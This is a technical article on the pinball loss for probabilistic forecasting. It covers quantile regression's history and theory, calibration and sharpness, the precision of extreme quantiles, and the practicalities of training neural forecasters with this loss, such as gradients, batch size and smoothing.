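# Quantile loss for probabilistic forecasting: definition, training and calibration in neural forecasters

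## Quantile forecasts and the pinball loss

The quantile loss scores quantile forecasts, such as a forecast that tomorrow's demand has a 90% chance of being at or below 100 units. It compares the forecast with the actual demand and returns a penalty. A model trained to keep the average penalty small over many past cases learns to predict the quantile. Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced the loss to regression in 1978, and many neural networks that forecast time series now learn by minimising it. Most of the forecasting literature calls it the pinball loss, and statisticians often call it the check function.

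### From one number to a distribution

A point forecast is a single number, such as 500 units. A probabilistic forecast is an estimate of the probability distribution of a future value given the history so far, as defined in the survey *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak et al., 2026). *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) illustrates the need for one with the example of a sales manager who asks for a single target figure. Too much stock costs money to hold and too little loses sales, and a single figure doesn't show how likely either is.

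The full version of such a forecast is the cumulative distribution function F, where F(x) is the probability that the outcome y is at most x. *Choice under uncertainty*, a chapter of an online textbook on demand forecasting, gives the example of normally distributed demand with mean 500 and standard deviation 20. F(490) is about 0.31 and F(510) is about 0.69, so demand has a 38% chance of falling between 490 and 510.

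The inverse of F maps a probability q, the quantile level, to a quantile, which is the value that the outcome has probability q of falling at or below. In the textbook's example, the quantiles at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are 474.4, 500 and 525.6. Forecasters write these as P10, P50 (the median) and P90.

Demand has a 10% chance of falling below P10 and a 10% chance of exceeding P90, so the range from 474.4 to 525.6 is an 80% prediction interval. A 95% interval runs from the 0.025 quantile to the 0.975 quantile, here from 460.8 to 539.2. A confidence interval instead expresses uncertainty about a fixed quantity, such as the mean, and is usually much narrower. Which quantiles to forecast depends on the decision, especially on how much a forecast that is too low costs compared with one that is too high.

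The quantile at level q is the smallest value x for which F(x) is at least q. The word "smallest" matters when outcomes are whole numbers. Suppose a product's daily sales average 0.3 units and follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts. The product sells nothing on 74% of days, so P10 and P50 are both 0. The chance of selling at most one unit is 96%, so P90 is 1, and even a perfect P90 forecast will be at or above the outcome 96% of the time, rather than 90%.

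In forecasting, the distribution is always conditional on what the forecaster knows, so two forecasters with different information can give different P90 values and both be correct.

### The loss and its graph

For an outcome y, a predicted quantile ŷ and a level q, the pinball loss is

L = q (y − ŷ) when y ≥ ŷ

L = (1 − q)(ŷ − y) when y < ŷ

*Canopy Tree Height Estimation Using Quantile Regression* (2026) states it in this form. Other papers, including *Toto 2.0* (2026), which presents a neural forecasting model, fold the two lines into one:

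L = (y − ŷ)(q − 1[y < ŷ])

The symbol 1[y < ŷ] equals 1 when the outcome falls below the forecast and 0 otherwise. When the outcome is above the forecast, the bracket is q, which gives the first line. When the outcome is below, the bracket is q − 1. Both q − 1 and y − ŷ are then negative, so their product can be written as (1 − q)(ŷ − y), which is the second line.

If a P90 forecast is 100 and the outcome is 120, the forecast is 20 too low and the loss is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If the outcome is 80, the forecast is 20 too high and the loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2, one ninth as much. For a P50 forecast of 100, either outcome would give a loss of 10. At low quantile levels, forecasts that are too high have the larger loss. At q = 0.2, the level the canopy paper uses as its illustration, an outcome of 120 gives a loss of 4 and an outcome of 80 gives a loss of 16.

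The loss, plotted against the error y − ŷ, is a V with its point at zero. The right arm, where the forecast is too low, has slope q. The left arm, where the forecast is too high, rises at a rate of 1 − q as it moves away from zero. At q = 0.9 the right arm is steep and the left arm nearly flat, at q = 0.1 the reverse is true, and at q = 0.5 the V is symmetric. The loss is also called the "check function" because the lopsided V looks somewhat like a check mark.

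Because the slopes are unequal, the forecast with the smallest expected loss is the q-quantile of the outcome, as *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity* (2026) notes. The unequal slopes also make the sign of the error important. Some forecasters define error as forecast minus outcome, as does *Error measures*, another chapter of the demand-forecasting textbook. If that error is used in a formula written for outcome minus forecast, a model meant to forecast the P90 is trained to forecast the P10 instead.

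At level 0.5, both slopes have magnitude one half, so the pinball loss is half the absolute error, |y − ŷ| / 2. Some texts call it simply the absolute error, since the factor of one half does not change which forecast minimizes the loss. The factor does matter when comparing published scores, because evaluation formulas often multiply the pinball loss by 2, while training formulas usually omit this factor of 2.

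The pinball loss has straight arms, unlike squared error. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) notes that a squared loss gives very large errors disproportionate weight, while a loss that grows in proportion to the error does not. In an example from *Error measures*, ten outcomes alternate between 10 and 12 and the forecast is always 11, so the mean absolute error and the mean squared error are both 1. Changing one outcome from 10 to 20 raises the mean absolute error to 1.8 and the mean squared error to 9. The pinball loss at level 0.5 rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

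Despite that robustness, the median can be a poor substitute for the mean. For the slow-selling product above, a forecast of zero every day minimises the expected absolute error but is useless for deciding how much to stock. A P50 forecast estimates the middle of the distribution, so someone who needs the average, or who needs to be safe against high demand, needs a different forecast, such as the mean or a higher quantile.

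### Origin, step and horizon

A forecast of Friday's demand made on Monday and one made on Thursday are different forecasts of the same outcome. Chatfield insists that a forecast state when it was made and how far ahead it looks. The time it was made is the forecast origin, and the number of periods ahead is the forecast step, h. The horizon, H, is the number of steps in the forecast, starting with step 1, the first period after the origin. Usage varies, and Chatfield calls h the horizon. A daily forecast with a horizon of 7 and the levels P10, P50 and P90 consists of 21 numbers for each origin.

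Intervals usually widen with the step, because the errors of the intervening periods accumulate. Exponential smoothing, a classical method, averages the latest observation, with weight α, and the previous forecast. Chatfield gives its error variance at step h as 1 + (h − 1)α² times the variance at step 1. With α = 0.5, the variance has doubled by step 5, and under normal errors the interval is about 1.4 times as wide. But for one seasonal method, Chatfield found that the intervals were widest near the seasonal peak, whatever the step.

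Separate intervals for each step also give little information about the whole path. If a forecast has a 95% interval for each of the next twelve months, the probability that at least one month falls outside its interval is far above 5%. It would be 46% if the misses were independent.

### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall at or below a predicted quantile, or inside a predicted interval. Suppose a shop has quiet and busy days. One forecaster predicts the same P10 and P90 every day, and another adjusts them to the kind of day.

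| Day | Outcome | Same every day: P10–P90 | Inside? | Adjusted: P10–P90 | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, quiet | 92 | 80–120 | yes | 78–102 | yes |
| 2, quiet | 76 | 80–120 | no | 78–102 | no |
| 3, busy | 108 | 80–120 | yes | 98–122 | yes |
| 4, quiet | 85 | 80–120 | yes | 78–102 | yes |
| 5, busy | 115 | 80–120 | yes | 98–122 | yes |
| 6, busy | 124 | 80–120 | no | 98–122 | no |
| 7, quiet | 97 | 80–120 | yes | 78–102 | yes |
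| 8, busy | 103 | 80–120 | yes | 98–122 | yes |
| 9, quiet | 89 | 80–120 | yes | 78–102 | yes |
| 10, busy | 111 | 80–120 | yes | 98–122 | yes |

Both forecasters have the same coverage, and it matches the nominal levels. One outcome in ten falls at or below P10, nine in ten fall at or below P90, and eight in ten fall inside the interval.

Calibration is this agreement between stated levels and observed coverage. A forecast is calibrated if events "declared to have probability p occur with relative frequency p" (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, conference abstract, 2004). Sharpness is how narrow the intervals are. The second forecaster's forecasts are sharper, with intervals 24 units wide against 40. The pinball loss also reflects this difference. Averaged over the ten days, it is 2.4 for the fixed forecast and 1.4 for the adjusted one, at both level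 0.1 and level 0.9.

In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) argue that a forecaster should aim for the sharpest forecasts that are still calibrated. Calibration is a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes, while sharpness depends only on the forecasts. One of their simulations shows why calibration is not enough. On each of 10,000 occasions, the centre of the outcome's distribution is drawn at random. An ideal forecaster knows that centre, while a second forecaster always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, much as someone might forecast tomorrow's temperature from historical averages. Both pass the usual calibration check, but the second forecaster's P10–P90 interval is about 41% wider.

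Ten outcomes are too few to establish calibration, which is a long-run property. If an 80% interval is exactly right and the days are independent, it will cover exactly eight outcomes out of ten only 30% of the time, and all ten about 11% of the time. *Error measures* gives a larger example, in which 95% intervals cover 90 outcomes out of 100. A chi-squared test comparing the observed and expected counts gives 5.26 against a critical value of 3.84, so the shortfall is probably not luck. The chapter also describes how a forecaster can cheat by issuing four extremely wide intervals and then one very narrow one, which gives about 80% coverage with worthless intervals. This is one reason to look at sharpness, or the pinball loss itself, alongside coverage.

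### Likelihood and sampling as alternatives

Many models produce a probabilistic forecast by assuming a named distribution and predicting its parameters instead of predicting quantiles directly. DeepAR, a recurrent neural network from 2020 that Besher and colleagues describe, outputs the parameters of a normal distribution for continuous data or a negative binomial for counts. Training maximises the likelihood, which is the probability (or probability density) that the predicted distribution assigns to the observed values. Any quantile can then be computed from the distribution, including ones not chosen in advance. The weakness is that the assumed shape may not suit the data. A normal distribution fitted to the slow-selling product, for example, would put substantial probability on negative sales. Likelihoods can also be difficult to train with. *Toto 2.0* replaced a mixture of Student-t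 distributions, a flexible heavy-tailed family, with nine quantiles and the pinball loss because the mixture became numerically unstable as the model was scaled up.

The other alternative is to draw sample paths. The model generates, say, 1,000 possible versions of the coming week, and the P90 for Wednesday is the value that 90% of the simulated Wednesdays fall at or below. A simple method adds randomly chosen past errors to a point forecast, while more elaborate ones use modern generative networks. Because each path covers the whole week, the paths can also be used to estimate quantiles for several days together, such as the P90 of the weekly total. That P90 can't be calculated from the seven daily P90s alone, and adding them up generally gives the wrong number. Sampling can be slow, and extreme quantiles need many paths.

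A model trained with the pinball loss needs neither an assumed distribution shape nor sampling, but it gives only the quantiles it was built to output, separately for each forecast step. A few quantiles are enough for many uses. The forecaster in *Does Normalization Choice Matter for Causal Large Time-Series Models?* (2026) outputs nine quantiles, at levels 0.1 to 0.9, and uses the median as its point forecast and the other eight as uncertainty bands.

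## 1978 to 1999: why minimising the loss gives a quantile

The pinball loss is a tilted version of the absolute error, which people used to fit lines long before anyone tilted it. In the 1750s, Roger Joseph Boscovich tried to estimate how much the earth flattens towards the poles from five measurements of the length of one degree of latitude, taken at places between Quito and Lapland. The five points did not lie on a line. Koenker's *Quantile Regression* (2005) describes how, in 1757, Boscovich chose the line with the smallest total absolute error among all lines whose errors add up to zero. Statisticians now call this approach least absolute deviations. It is about fifty years older than least squares, which Legendre published in 1805.

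Least squares was much easier to compute, and the older method fell out of use for most of a century. Francis Edgeworth revived it in 1888 and dropped the condition that the errors add up to zero. The arithmetic remained so awkward that Edgeworth later admitted it required "the attention of a mathematician".

Least absolute deviations gives the median when fitting a single number instead of a line. For the outcomes 2, 4, 5, 9 and 20, the distances from the median, 5, add up to 23, while the distances from the mean, 8, add up to 26. Raising a guess by one unit brings it one unit closer to every outcome above it and one unit further from every outcome below it, so raising it reduces the total distance only while more outcomes lie above than below.

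Giving the two sides unequal weights moves the balance point from the median to another quantile. Decision theorists knew this by the 1960s, and Koenker's book *Quantile Regression* cites a 1967 textbook that treats it as a standard exercise. But Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, knows of nobody before the mid-1970s who thought of fitting regression lines for quantiles other than the median. Bassett and Koenker (1974) took up the idea in a University of Illinois working paper, *Generalized sample quantile estimators for the linear model*. Koenker and Bassett (1978) brought it to a wide audience with *Regression Quantiles*, published in *Econometrica*. Koenker and Hallock (2001), in an article also called *Quantile Regression*, present median regression as the central case of the method.

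### The slope of the expected loss

Let F be the distribution function of the outcome y. The expected pinball loss of a forecast ŷ has one part for outcomes above the forecast and one for outcomes below it:

expected loss = q × E[(y − ŷ) if y > ŷ, else 0] + (1 − q) × E[(ŷ − y) if y < ŷ, else 0]

Now raise ŷ by a tiny amount. With probability 1 − F(ŷ) the outcome is above the forecast, and the loss falls at rate q. With probability F(ŷ) the outcome is below, and the loss rises at rate 1 − q. The derivative of the expected loss is therefore

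−q (1 − F(ŷ)) + (1 − q) F(ŷ) = F(ŷ) − q

F never decreases, so this derivative increases from near −q for very low forecasts to near 1 − q for very high ones. The expected loss therefore falls and then rises, with its minimum where F(ŷ) = q, which is the definition of the q-quantile.

For the normally distributed demand from the previous section, with mean 500 and standard deviation 20, and the level 0.9, F is 0.69 at a forecast of 510. The slope of the expected loss there is −0.21, so each extra unit lowers the expected loss by about 0.21. At 540, F is 0.977 and the slope is +0.077. The slope is zero at 525.6, the P90.

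The same argument works when the forecaster has information x, such as the day of the week. F becomes the distribution of y given x, and the best forecast for each x is that distribution's quantile. A model that could choose a separate forecast for every x would minimise the average loss by predicting the conditional quantile each time. Real models have less freedom, and their form and data limit how close they get.

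If F is flat at height q, the expected loss has slope zero along the flat stretch, and every point there minimises it. For a fair die at level 0.5, F equals 0.5 from 3 up to 4, so any forecast from 3 to 4 is equally good. By convention, statisticians take the smallest. If F jumps past q without equalling it, the slope of the expected loss changes from negative to positive at the jump, so the jump point is the minimiser. This happens at level 0.9 for the slow-selling product in the previous section, where the minimiser is 1.

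### Five outcomes by hand

With a sample instead of a known distribution, the forecaster adds up the loss over the observed outcomes. Here are the sums for 2, 4, 5, 9 and 20 at level 0.7.

| Forecast | Loss from outcomes above | Loss from outcomes below | Summed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.0 | 0 | 21.0 |
| 4 | 15.4 | 0.6 | 16.0 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| 9 | 7.7 | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |

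The summed loss is smallest at 9, the fourth of the five outcomes. Between two neighbouring outcomes, its slope is the number of outcomes at or below the forecast minus qn, where n is the sample size. Here qn is 3.5, so the slope is 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 between 5 and 9 and 4 − 3.5 = +0.5 between 9 and 20. The sum therefore falls until 9 and rises after it.

At level 0.6, qn is exactly 3 and the slope between 5 and 9 is zero, so every forecast from 5 to 9 has the same summed loss, 13. This happens whenever qn is a whole number, unless the outcomes ranked qn and qn + 1 are equal. With many outcomes the flat stretch is usually short, and Koenker thinks the ambiguity matters little in practice.

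Sorting the outcomes and counting would also have given the answer 9. In Koenker's words, the loss has "replaced sorting by optimizing". This is useful because sorting stops working once each outcome has its own circumstances. There is no useful way to sort sales from a rainy Monday together with sales from a sunny Saturday, but we can add up their losses under a model that gives each day its own forecast.

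### Fitting a line

The simplest such model is a line, ŷ = a + bx. Quantile regression chooses a and b to minimise the summed pinball loss, and fits a separate line for each quantile level. Models with more inputs have more coefficients but are fitted the same way.

The loss has a corner at zero, so setting derivatives to zero and solving, as in least squares, doesn't work. But the problem can become a linear programme, which means minimising a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. Write each error as a difference of two non-negative numbers:

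y − (a + bx) = u − v, with u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0

We then minimise the sum of q u + (1 − q) v over all observations. If u and v were both positive for some observation, subtracting the same small amount from each would lower the sum without changing their difference. So at the minimum at least one of them is zero. The other equals the size of the error, so each observation's term is its pinball loss.

If a linear programme has a solution, it has one at a corner of the region its constraints allow. In quantile regression, a corner is a fit that passes exactly through as many data points as the model has coefficients. A straight line has two coefficients, so at any quantile level some best line passes through two of the points. In *L-Estimation for Linear Models*, Koenker and Portnoy (1986) compare these fits to sorted outcomes, with small groups of observations in place of single ones.

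Boscovich's five points have ten such lines. Koenker refitted the data with the pinball loss and found that only four of the ten ever win. Below level 0.21 the best line passes through Quito and Rome, and from 0.21 to 0.48 through Quito and Paris. From there to 0.78 it passes through Quito and Lapland, and above 0.78 through the Cape of Good Hope and Lapland. (If one extends the last two lines to the pole, the one for the higher level is the lower of the two, an error called quantile crossing.)

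Koenker and D'Orey (1985), in *Computing Regression Quantiles*, adapted an existing program for least absolute deviations. It used the simplex method, which moves from corner to corner of the allowed region, lowering the loss. For a single level, the change took a few lines of code. To get every level, their program finds the level at which the current solution stops being the best, replaces one of the data points the fit passes through with another, and continues. In problems with fewer than 10 coefficients and fewer than 500 observations, they found that room for 2n to 3n solutions was enough to store all the distinct ones, where n is the number of observations. Koenker's web page *Quantile Regression* also offers a later program, which Koenker and Portnoy described in 1997. It uses an interior-point method, which approaches the solution through the inside of the allowed region instead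 of along its edges.

All of this relies on ŷ being linear in the coefficients. If it isn't, as in a neural network, the loss stays the same but minimising it is no longer a linear programme. In 1996, Koenker and Park published an iterative version of the interior-point method for nonlinear models.

The original theory assumed that the true conditional quantiles were linear in the inputs, but they may not be. Angrist, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val studied linear quantile regression as an approximation when they are not, and illustrated it with US census wages from 1980, 1990 and 2000. Their fits suggest that wage inequality among otherwise similar workers kept growing in the 1990s, mainly in the upper half of the distribution. A regression line for average wages alone could not have shown where in the distribution inequality grew.

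### Counting outcomes below the fit

Koenker recalls that the work with Bassett began with an observation about counts. If the model has an intercept, a constant that moves the whole fit up or down, then a fit at level 0.9 has about 90% of the observed outcomes below it. (Koenker's sentence about this in the 2017 survey swaps the shares above and below, but the inequality after it is right.)

Let N be the number of outcomes strictly below the fit and Z the number exactly on it. The claim is that

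N ≤ qn ≤ N + Z

To prove the right-hand side, raise the intercept by a small amount ε, too small for the fit to reach any outcome above it. The N + Z outcomes on or below the old fit each add (1 − q)ε to the loss. The other n − N − Z outcomes each take away qε. The total change is

(1 − q)(N + Z)ε − q(n − N − Z)ε = (N + Z − qn)ε

The old fit minimised the loss, so this change can't be negative, and N + Z is at least qn. The left-hand inequality follows from lowering the intercept by ε. The N outcomes below the fit each reduce the loss by (1 − q)ε, and the other n − N each increase it by qε. The total change is (qn − N)ε, which also can't be negative, so N is at most qn.

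Z, the number of outcomes exactly on the fit, usually equals the number of coefficients. With 1,000 outcomes, four coefficients and q = 0.9, between 896 and 900 outcomes then lie strictly below the fit.

The proof does not require a linear model. It applies to any model with a free constant, provided that training reaches a minimum with respect to that constant and the constant is not penalised. The proof also works for groups. If a model has a separate constant for busy days, the fit can be moved on those days alone, so the counts must balance there too. Without that constant, the counts are guaranteed to balance only overall, and a P90 line could sit above every outcome on quiet days but above only 80% of outcomes on busy days.

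The guarantee covers only the outcomes used for fitting. Suppose the model is a single number fitted to ten outcomes. The ninth smallest outcome minimises the loss at level 0.9, and nine of the ten outcomes are at or below it. An eleventh outcome drawn from the same continuous distribution is equally likely to land in any of the eleven gaps that the ten outcomes create. Nine of those gaps are below the forecast, so the new outcome falls below it with probability 9/11, or about 82%.

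That shortfall arises even with one coefficient and a data distribution that stays the same between fitting and forecasting. Each additional coefficient lets the model fit the noise in its sample more closely. A model with as many coefficients as outcomes can fit all of them exactly. Then N is 0 and Z is n, so the inequality holds but no longer constrains anything. We should therefore expect a flexible model to under-cover on new data, even if its counts balance perfectly in training.

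### Outliers and transformations

Each outcome pulls the fit towards itself, with strength q if it is above the fit and 1 − q if it is below, however far away it is. If the largest of the five outcomes changes from 20 to 2,000, the 0.7 quantile stays at 9, while the mean, which minimises the squared error, rises from 8 to 404.

The same is true of median lines. In Boscovich's data, the median line passes through Quito and Lapland, and the Cape of Good Hope is above it. Raising the Cape's measurement by any amount would not move the line.

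This robustness has limits. At level 0.9 the minimiser for the five outcomes is the largest one, so changing 20 to 2,000 changes the forecast to 2,000. High quantiles are robust to outliers only if the sample has enough outcomes above them. In regression, an observation with an extreme input x can also shift the fitted line, because its pull on the slope is x multiplied by q or 1 − q.

Quantiles also transform in the same way as the variable when the transformation preserves order, as the logarithm does. If ŷ is the P90 of demand, then log ŷ is the P90 of log demand, because demand is at or below ŷ exactly when log demand is at or below log ŷ. A forecaster can therefore train a model on log demand and take the exponential of its P90 to get a P90 for demand.

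The mean doesn't have this property. The logarithms of 2, 4, 5, 9 and 20 average 1.78, and the exponential of that is 5.9, well below the mean of 8. The 0.7 quantile of the logarithms is 2.20, and its exponential is 9, which is also the 0.7 quantile of the original numbers. A transformation that reverses the order, such as changing the sign, turns the quantile at level q into the one at level 1 − q.

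Recording negative values as 0 also preserves order, if ties are allowed, so the quantile of the recorded values is the larger of 0 and the true quantile. Koenker describes how James Powell used this in 1986 to fit quantile regressions to such records, by putting the larger of 0 and the line's value into the loss. The same method works for sales, which can't exceed the stock on the shelf, if the loss uses the smaller of the stock and the line's value.

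The logarithm result holds for true quantiles but may not hold exactly for fitted ones. A straight line fitted to log demand is a curve on the original scale, so it generally gives different forecasts from a straight line fitted to demand. But changing the units rescales fitted quantiles exactly. Measuring demand in dozens instead of single items divides every fitted quantile by exactly 12, a property that Koenker and Portnoy credit to the 1978 paper.

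### The precision of extreme quantiles

A P99 is harder to estimate than a median. For a sample of n independent outcomes, the variance of the estimated quantile is approximately

q(1 − q) / (n f²)

where f is the probability density of the outcome at the true quantile. To see where this comes from, count the share of the sample at or below the true quantile. That share averages q and has variance q(1 − q)/n, like the share of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Suppose the share is 0.92 when it should be 0.90. The sample quantile is then too low, by about 0.02 divided by f, because f measures how fast the share grows as one moves along the axis. Dividing the error in the share by f divides its variance by f².

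For a standard normal outcome, the formula gives:

| Level q | Density f | Variance of the estimate | Standard error with 1,000 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.57/n | 0.040 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 2.9/n | 0.054 |
| 0.99 | 0.027 | 13.9/n | 0.118 |

It takes almost nine times as many outcomes to estimate the P99 as precisely as the median. As Arellano (2009) explains in *Quantile methods*, the numerator q(1 − q) shrinks towards the extremes, which makes the estimate more precise, but the low density there makes it less precise. The density usually has the larger effect. An exception is an outcome spread evenly between two limits, whose extreme quantiles are the easiest to estimate because its density doesn't fall towards the limits.

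Heavy tails make extreme quantiles much harder to estimate. For a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces far more extreme values than the normal, the variance of the estimated quantile is about 1.9/n at the median and about 280/n at level 0.99, where n is the sample size.

The density f also determines how sharply the expected loss curves. The first derivative of the expected loss is F(ŷ) − q, so the second derivative is f(ŷ). For a normal outcome, the curvature at the minimum is fifteen times smaller at level 0.99 than at the median, so a forecast can be some way from the true P99 with little increase in the average loss.

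When the data are normal, the median needs 57% more observations than the mean to reach the same variance. This comparison depends on normality. Edgeworth showed in the 1880s that if half the outcomes come from one normal distribution and half from another with the same centre, the median is more precise than the mean when one standard deviation is more than 2.25 times the other. Koenker and Bassett also suggested estimators built on regression quantiles that are nearly as efficient as least squares when the errors are normal.

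In regression, the same factor, q(1 − q)/f², multiplies a matrix that depends on the inputs, at least when the errors have the same distribution for every x. Using the formula also requires estimating f, for example from the share of outcomes that fall within a small distance of the fitted quantile, but few outcomes fall that close at extreme levels.

The formula is an approximation for large samples, and it fails when very few outcomes lie beyond the quantile. With 50 outcomes, the minimiser at level 0.99 is the largest outcome. A new outcome from the same distribution exceeds it with probability 1/51, about twice the intended 1%.

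## 2000 to 2015: training neural networks on the pinball loss

Linear quantile regression gives each input a constant effect on the forecast. This doesn't suit electricity demand, for example, which rises in both cold and hot weather. A neural network can fit such nonlinear relationships. The simplest kind, with one hidden layer, computes several weighted sums of the inputs, passes each through a fixed nonlinear function, and adds up the results using a second set of weights. Training can still choose the weights to minimize the pinball loss, but linear programming no longer applies, and the training loss can have many local minima.

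### The first quantile networks

In 1992, Halbert White proved that networks with one hidden layer, trained on the pinball loss, converge to the true conditional quantile as the sample grows, provided the network grows with it. The proof covered time series, whose observations depend on one another, and did not require training to find the exact minimum of the loss. *Quantile regression with ReLU Networks* (Madrid Padilla, Tansey and Chen, 2020) begins its account of the theory with this result.

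An early application was in finance, where a bank that holds a currency for several days wants to know the low quantiles of its return over the whole period. The 0.01 quantile gives the loss that the bank has a 1% chance of exceeding, known as Value-at-Risk. The standard approach was a GARCH model, which predicts each day's variance from recent variances and squared returns. Getting a quantile from a variance requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. In *A Quantile Regression Neural Network Approach to Estimating the Conditional Density*, Taylor (2000) trained a network to estimate the quantiles of multi-period returns directly. Taylor compared it with GARCH-based quantiles on daily exchange rates and concluded that the new method "offers a useful alternative".

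Alex Cannon's 2011 paper on quantile regression networks came with qrnn, a free R package. Its example task is downscaling, which means estimating local weather from coarse, large-scale data. According to R Documentation's *Daily precipitation data at Vancouver Int'l Airport (YVR)*, the data are daily rainfall totals from 1971 to 2000 and three predictors: sea-level pressure, humidity and the height of a pressure surface.

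Rainfall can't be negative and is often exactly zero, so Cannon's network outputs the larger of zero and its raw forecast, as James Powell's 1986 method did for linear models. In the manual, *Quantile Regression Neural Network*, Cannon (2024) fits the 75th percentile of rainfall with a network of two hidden units, using one day in every fifty, or about 220 days. The example plots how each predictor affects the forecast, next to the same plots for a linear model, but doesn't test whether the network forecasts better than the linear model. Cannon advises that one hidden layer is usually enough, and offers a penalty on large weights and averaging over several networks to limit overfitting.

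### Gradients that ignore the size of the miss

Most networks learn by gradient descent. Each step calculates how the average loss on a batch, a random subset of the training examples, would change with each weight. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets how far.

By the chain rule, the derivative of an example's loss with respect to a weight is the derivative of the loss with respect to the forecast, multiplied by the derivative of the forecast with respect to the weight. For the pinball loss, the first factor is

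−q when y > ŷ

1 − q when y < ŷ

At level 0.9, an outcome one unit above the forecast and an outcome a thousand units above it both contribute −0.9 to the gradient. With squared error, they would contribute −2 and −2,000. The pinball loss therefore keeps the fit robust to outliers, but its gradient does not indicate how far the forecast has to move.

Unlike the squared-error gradient, the pinball gradient does not shrink as the forecast approaches the outcome. If the outcome is always 10, the model is a single number, and the quantile level is 0.5, then a learning rate of 1 moves the forecast by 0.5 at each step. A forecast of 9.9 moves to 10.4, then back to 9.9, and keeps alternating between the two. With squared error and a learning rate of 0.25, each step would halve the gap, taking the forecast from 9.9 to 9.95 to 9.975. Training on the pinball loss therefore usually ends with a much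 lower learning rate than it started with. Madrid Padilla and colleagues, for example, began at 0.1 and repeatedly halved it.

The second derivative of the pinball loss is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist. Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature to set its step, so it can't work with a single example or a whole batch. Only the expected loss has curvature, equal to the density f(ŷ). Where outcomes are sparse, the average gradient therefore barely changes as the forecast moves, and training is slow.

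### Tail levels and batch size

At the correct forecast, the gradients from outcomes above and below it should cancel. In a batch of 1,000 examples at level 0.99, about 10 outcomes lie above the correct P99, and each pulls the forecast up with weight 0.99, for a total of 9.9. The other 990 each pull it down with weight 0.01, also for a total of 9.9.

Even when the forecast is correct, the gradients from outcomes above and below it cancel only on average. If K outcomes in a batch lie above the forecast, the summed gradient is 10 − K, and K varies from batch to batch with a standard deviation of about 3.1. A batch with 13 outcomes above the forecast raises it, and a batch with 7 lowers it.

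Whether that noise matters depends on the size of the average gradient. If the outcomes are normal and the forecast is off by a tenth of a standard deviation, the average gradient is about 0.1 times the standard normal density at the quantile.

| Level q | Average gradient from the error | Noise in a batch of 1,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.016 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.018 | 0.0095 | 1.8 |
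| 0.99 | 0.0027 | 0.0031 | 0.8 |

The noise is smallest at level 0.99, but the signal shrinks even more. The signal-to-noise ratio improves with the square root of the batch size, so a P99 needs a batch nearly nine times as large as a median does for equally reliable steps. The same factor applies to sample quantiles.

When a network trains at level 0.99 on small batches, its forecast slides down for a few steps, jumps up, and slides down again. A batch of 32 has a 72% chance of containing no outcome above the correct P99. Every example then pushes the forecast down, with an average gradient of 0.01. When exactly one outcome lies above, the average gradient is −0.021, which pushes the forecast up about twice as hard. A larger batch reduces these swings, as does a lower learning rate, which spreads each adjustment over more batches.

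A P99 forecast also recovers more slowly from starting too high than from starting too low. Suppose the model is a single number trained with a learning rate of 1. If it starts 100 units below every outcome, it rises by 0.99 per step and reaches the outcomes in about 100 steps. If it starts 100 units above every outcome, it falls by 0.01 per step and needs 10,000 steps.

The Adam optimiser, which Cannon's package offers for large datasets, reduces this problem. It divides each weight's step by the recent typical size of that weight's gradient, so weights used only for the P99 output can change at a normal rate. But most networks that forecast several levels share their earlier layers across those levels. At the correct forecast, one example's gradient has a typical size of 0.5 at the median and 0.1 at level 0.99, so the shared layers learn mainly from the central levels.

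### Smoothing the kink

At the kink, where the outcome equals the forecast, the loss has no single slope. Any number from −q to 1 − q is a valid subgradient, meaning the slope of a line that touches the loss at that point and never rises above it. Software picks one, and the choice can depend on whether the inequality in the code is strict. If the indicator in the loss formula is 1[y < ŷ], a tie gives −q, and if it is 1[y ≤ ŷ], a tie gives 1 − q, although the loss is zero in both cases. Ties are rare when outcomes are continuous but common for sales or rainfall with many zeros, if the network can output exactly zero.

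The larger problem is that the gradient jumps from −q to 1 − q at the kink. Cannon smooths the kink with the Huber function, which replaces the point of the V with a small parabola. For an error u = y − ŷ and a width ε, the function replaces |u| with u²/(2ε) when |u| ≤ ε and with |u| − ε/2 otherwise. Cannon multiplies the result by q for positive errors and by 1 − q for negative ones. The gradient then passes through zero without a jump, so optimization methods that need derivatives work.

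The parabola also moves the minimum of the loss. When ε is very large, every error falls in the quadratic part, and the model learns an expectile instead of a quantile. The expectile at level 0.5 is the mean, so Cannon offers this as a way to fit ordinary least squares with the same code. For the normally distributed demand with mean 500 and standard deviation 20, the expectile at level 0.9 is 517.2, and demand falls at or below it only 81% of the time. A small ε moves the minimum less: at ε = 5 it is at 523.8, against a true P90 of 525.6. Cannon's package therefore uses a simplified version of finite smoothing, which fits the network with a wide parabola first, then narrows the parabola and continues from the weights already found.

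Convolution smoothing, a more recent alternative, averages the pinball loss over a small window around each error. The bandwidth, h, sets the width of the window, and the kernel is a function that sets the weight of each point in it. This is the same as adding a little random noise to every outcome and taking the expected pinball loss. With a uniform kernel, q = 0.9 and h = 10, an outcome 5 units above the forecast gives a gradient of −0.65 instead of −0.9, and an outcome 5 units below gives −0.15 instead of +0.1. Outcomes more than 10 units away still give −0.9 or +0.1.

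The noise widens the distribution, so the minimum moves outwards, whereas Huber smoothing moves it inwards. In the demand example, a Gaussian kernel with h = 5 gives a P90 of 526.4, which is 0.8 too high, and h = 10 gives 528.7, about 3 too high. Doubling the bandwidth roughly quadruples the error, so a small bandwidth reduces accuracy very little.

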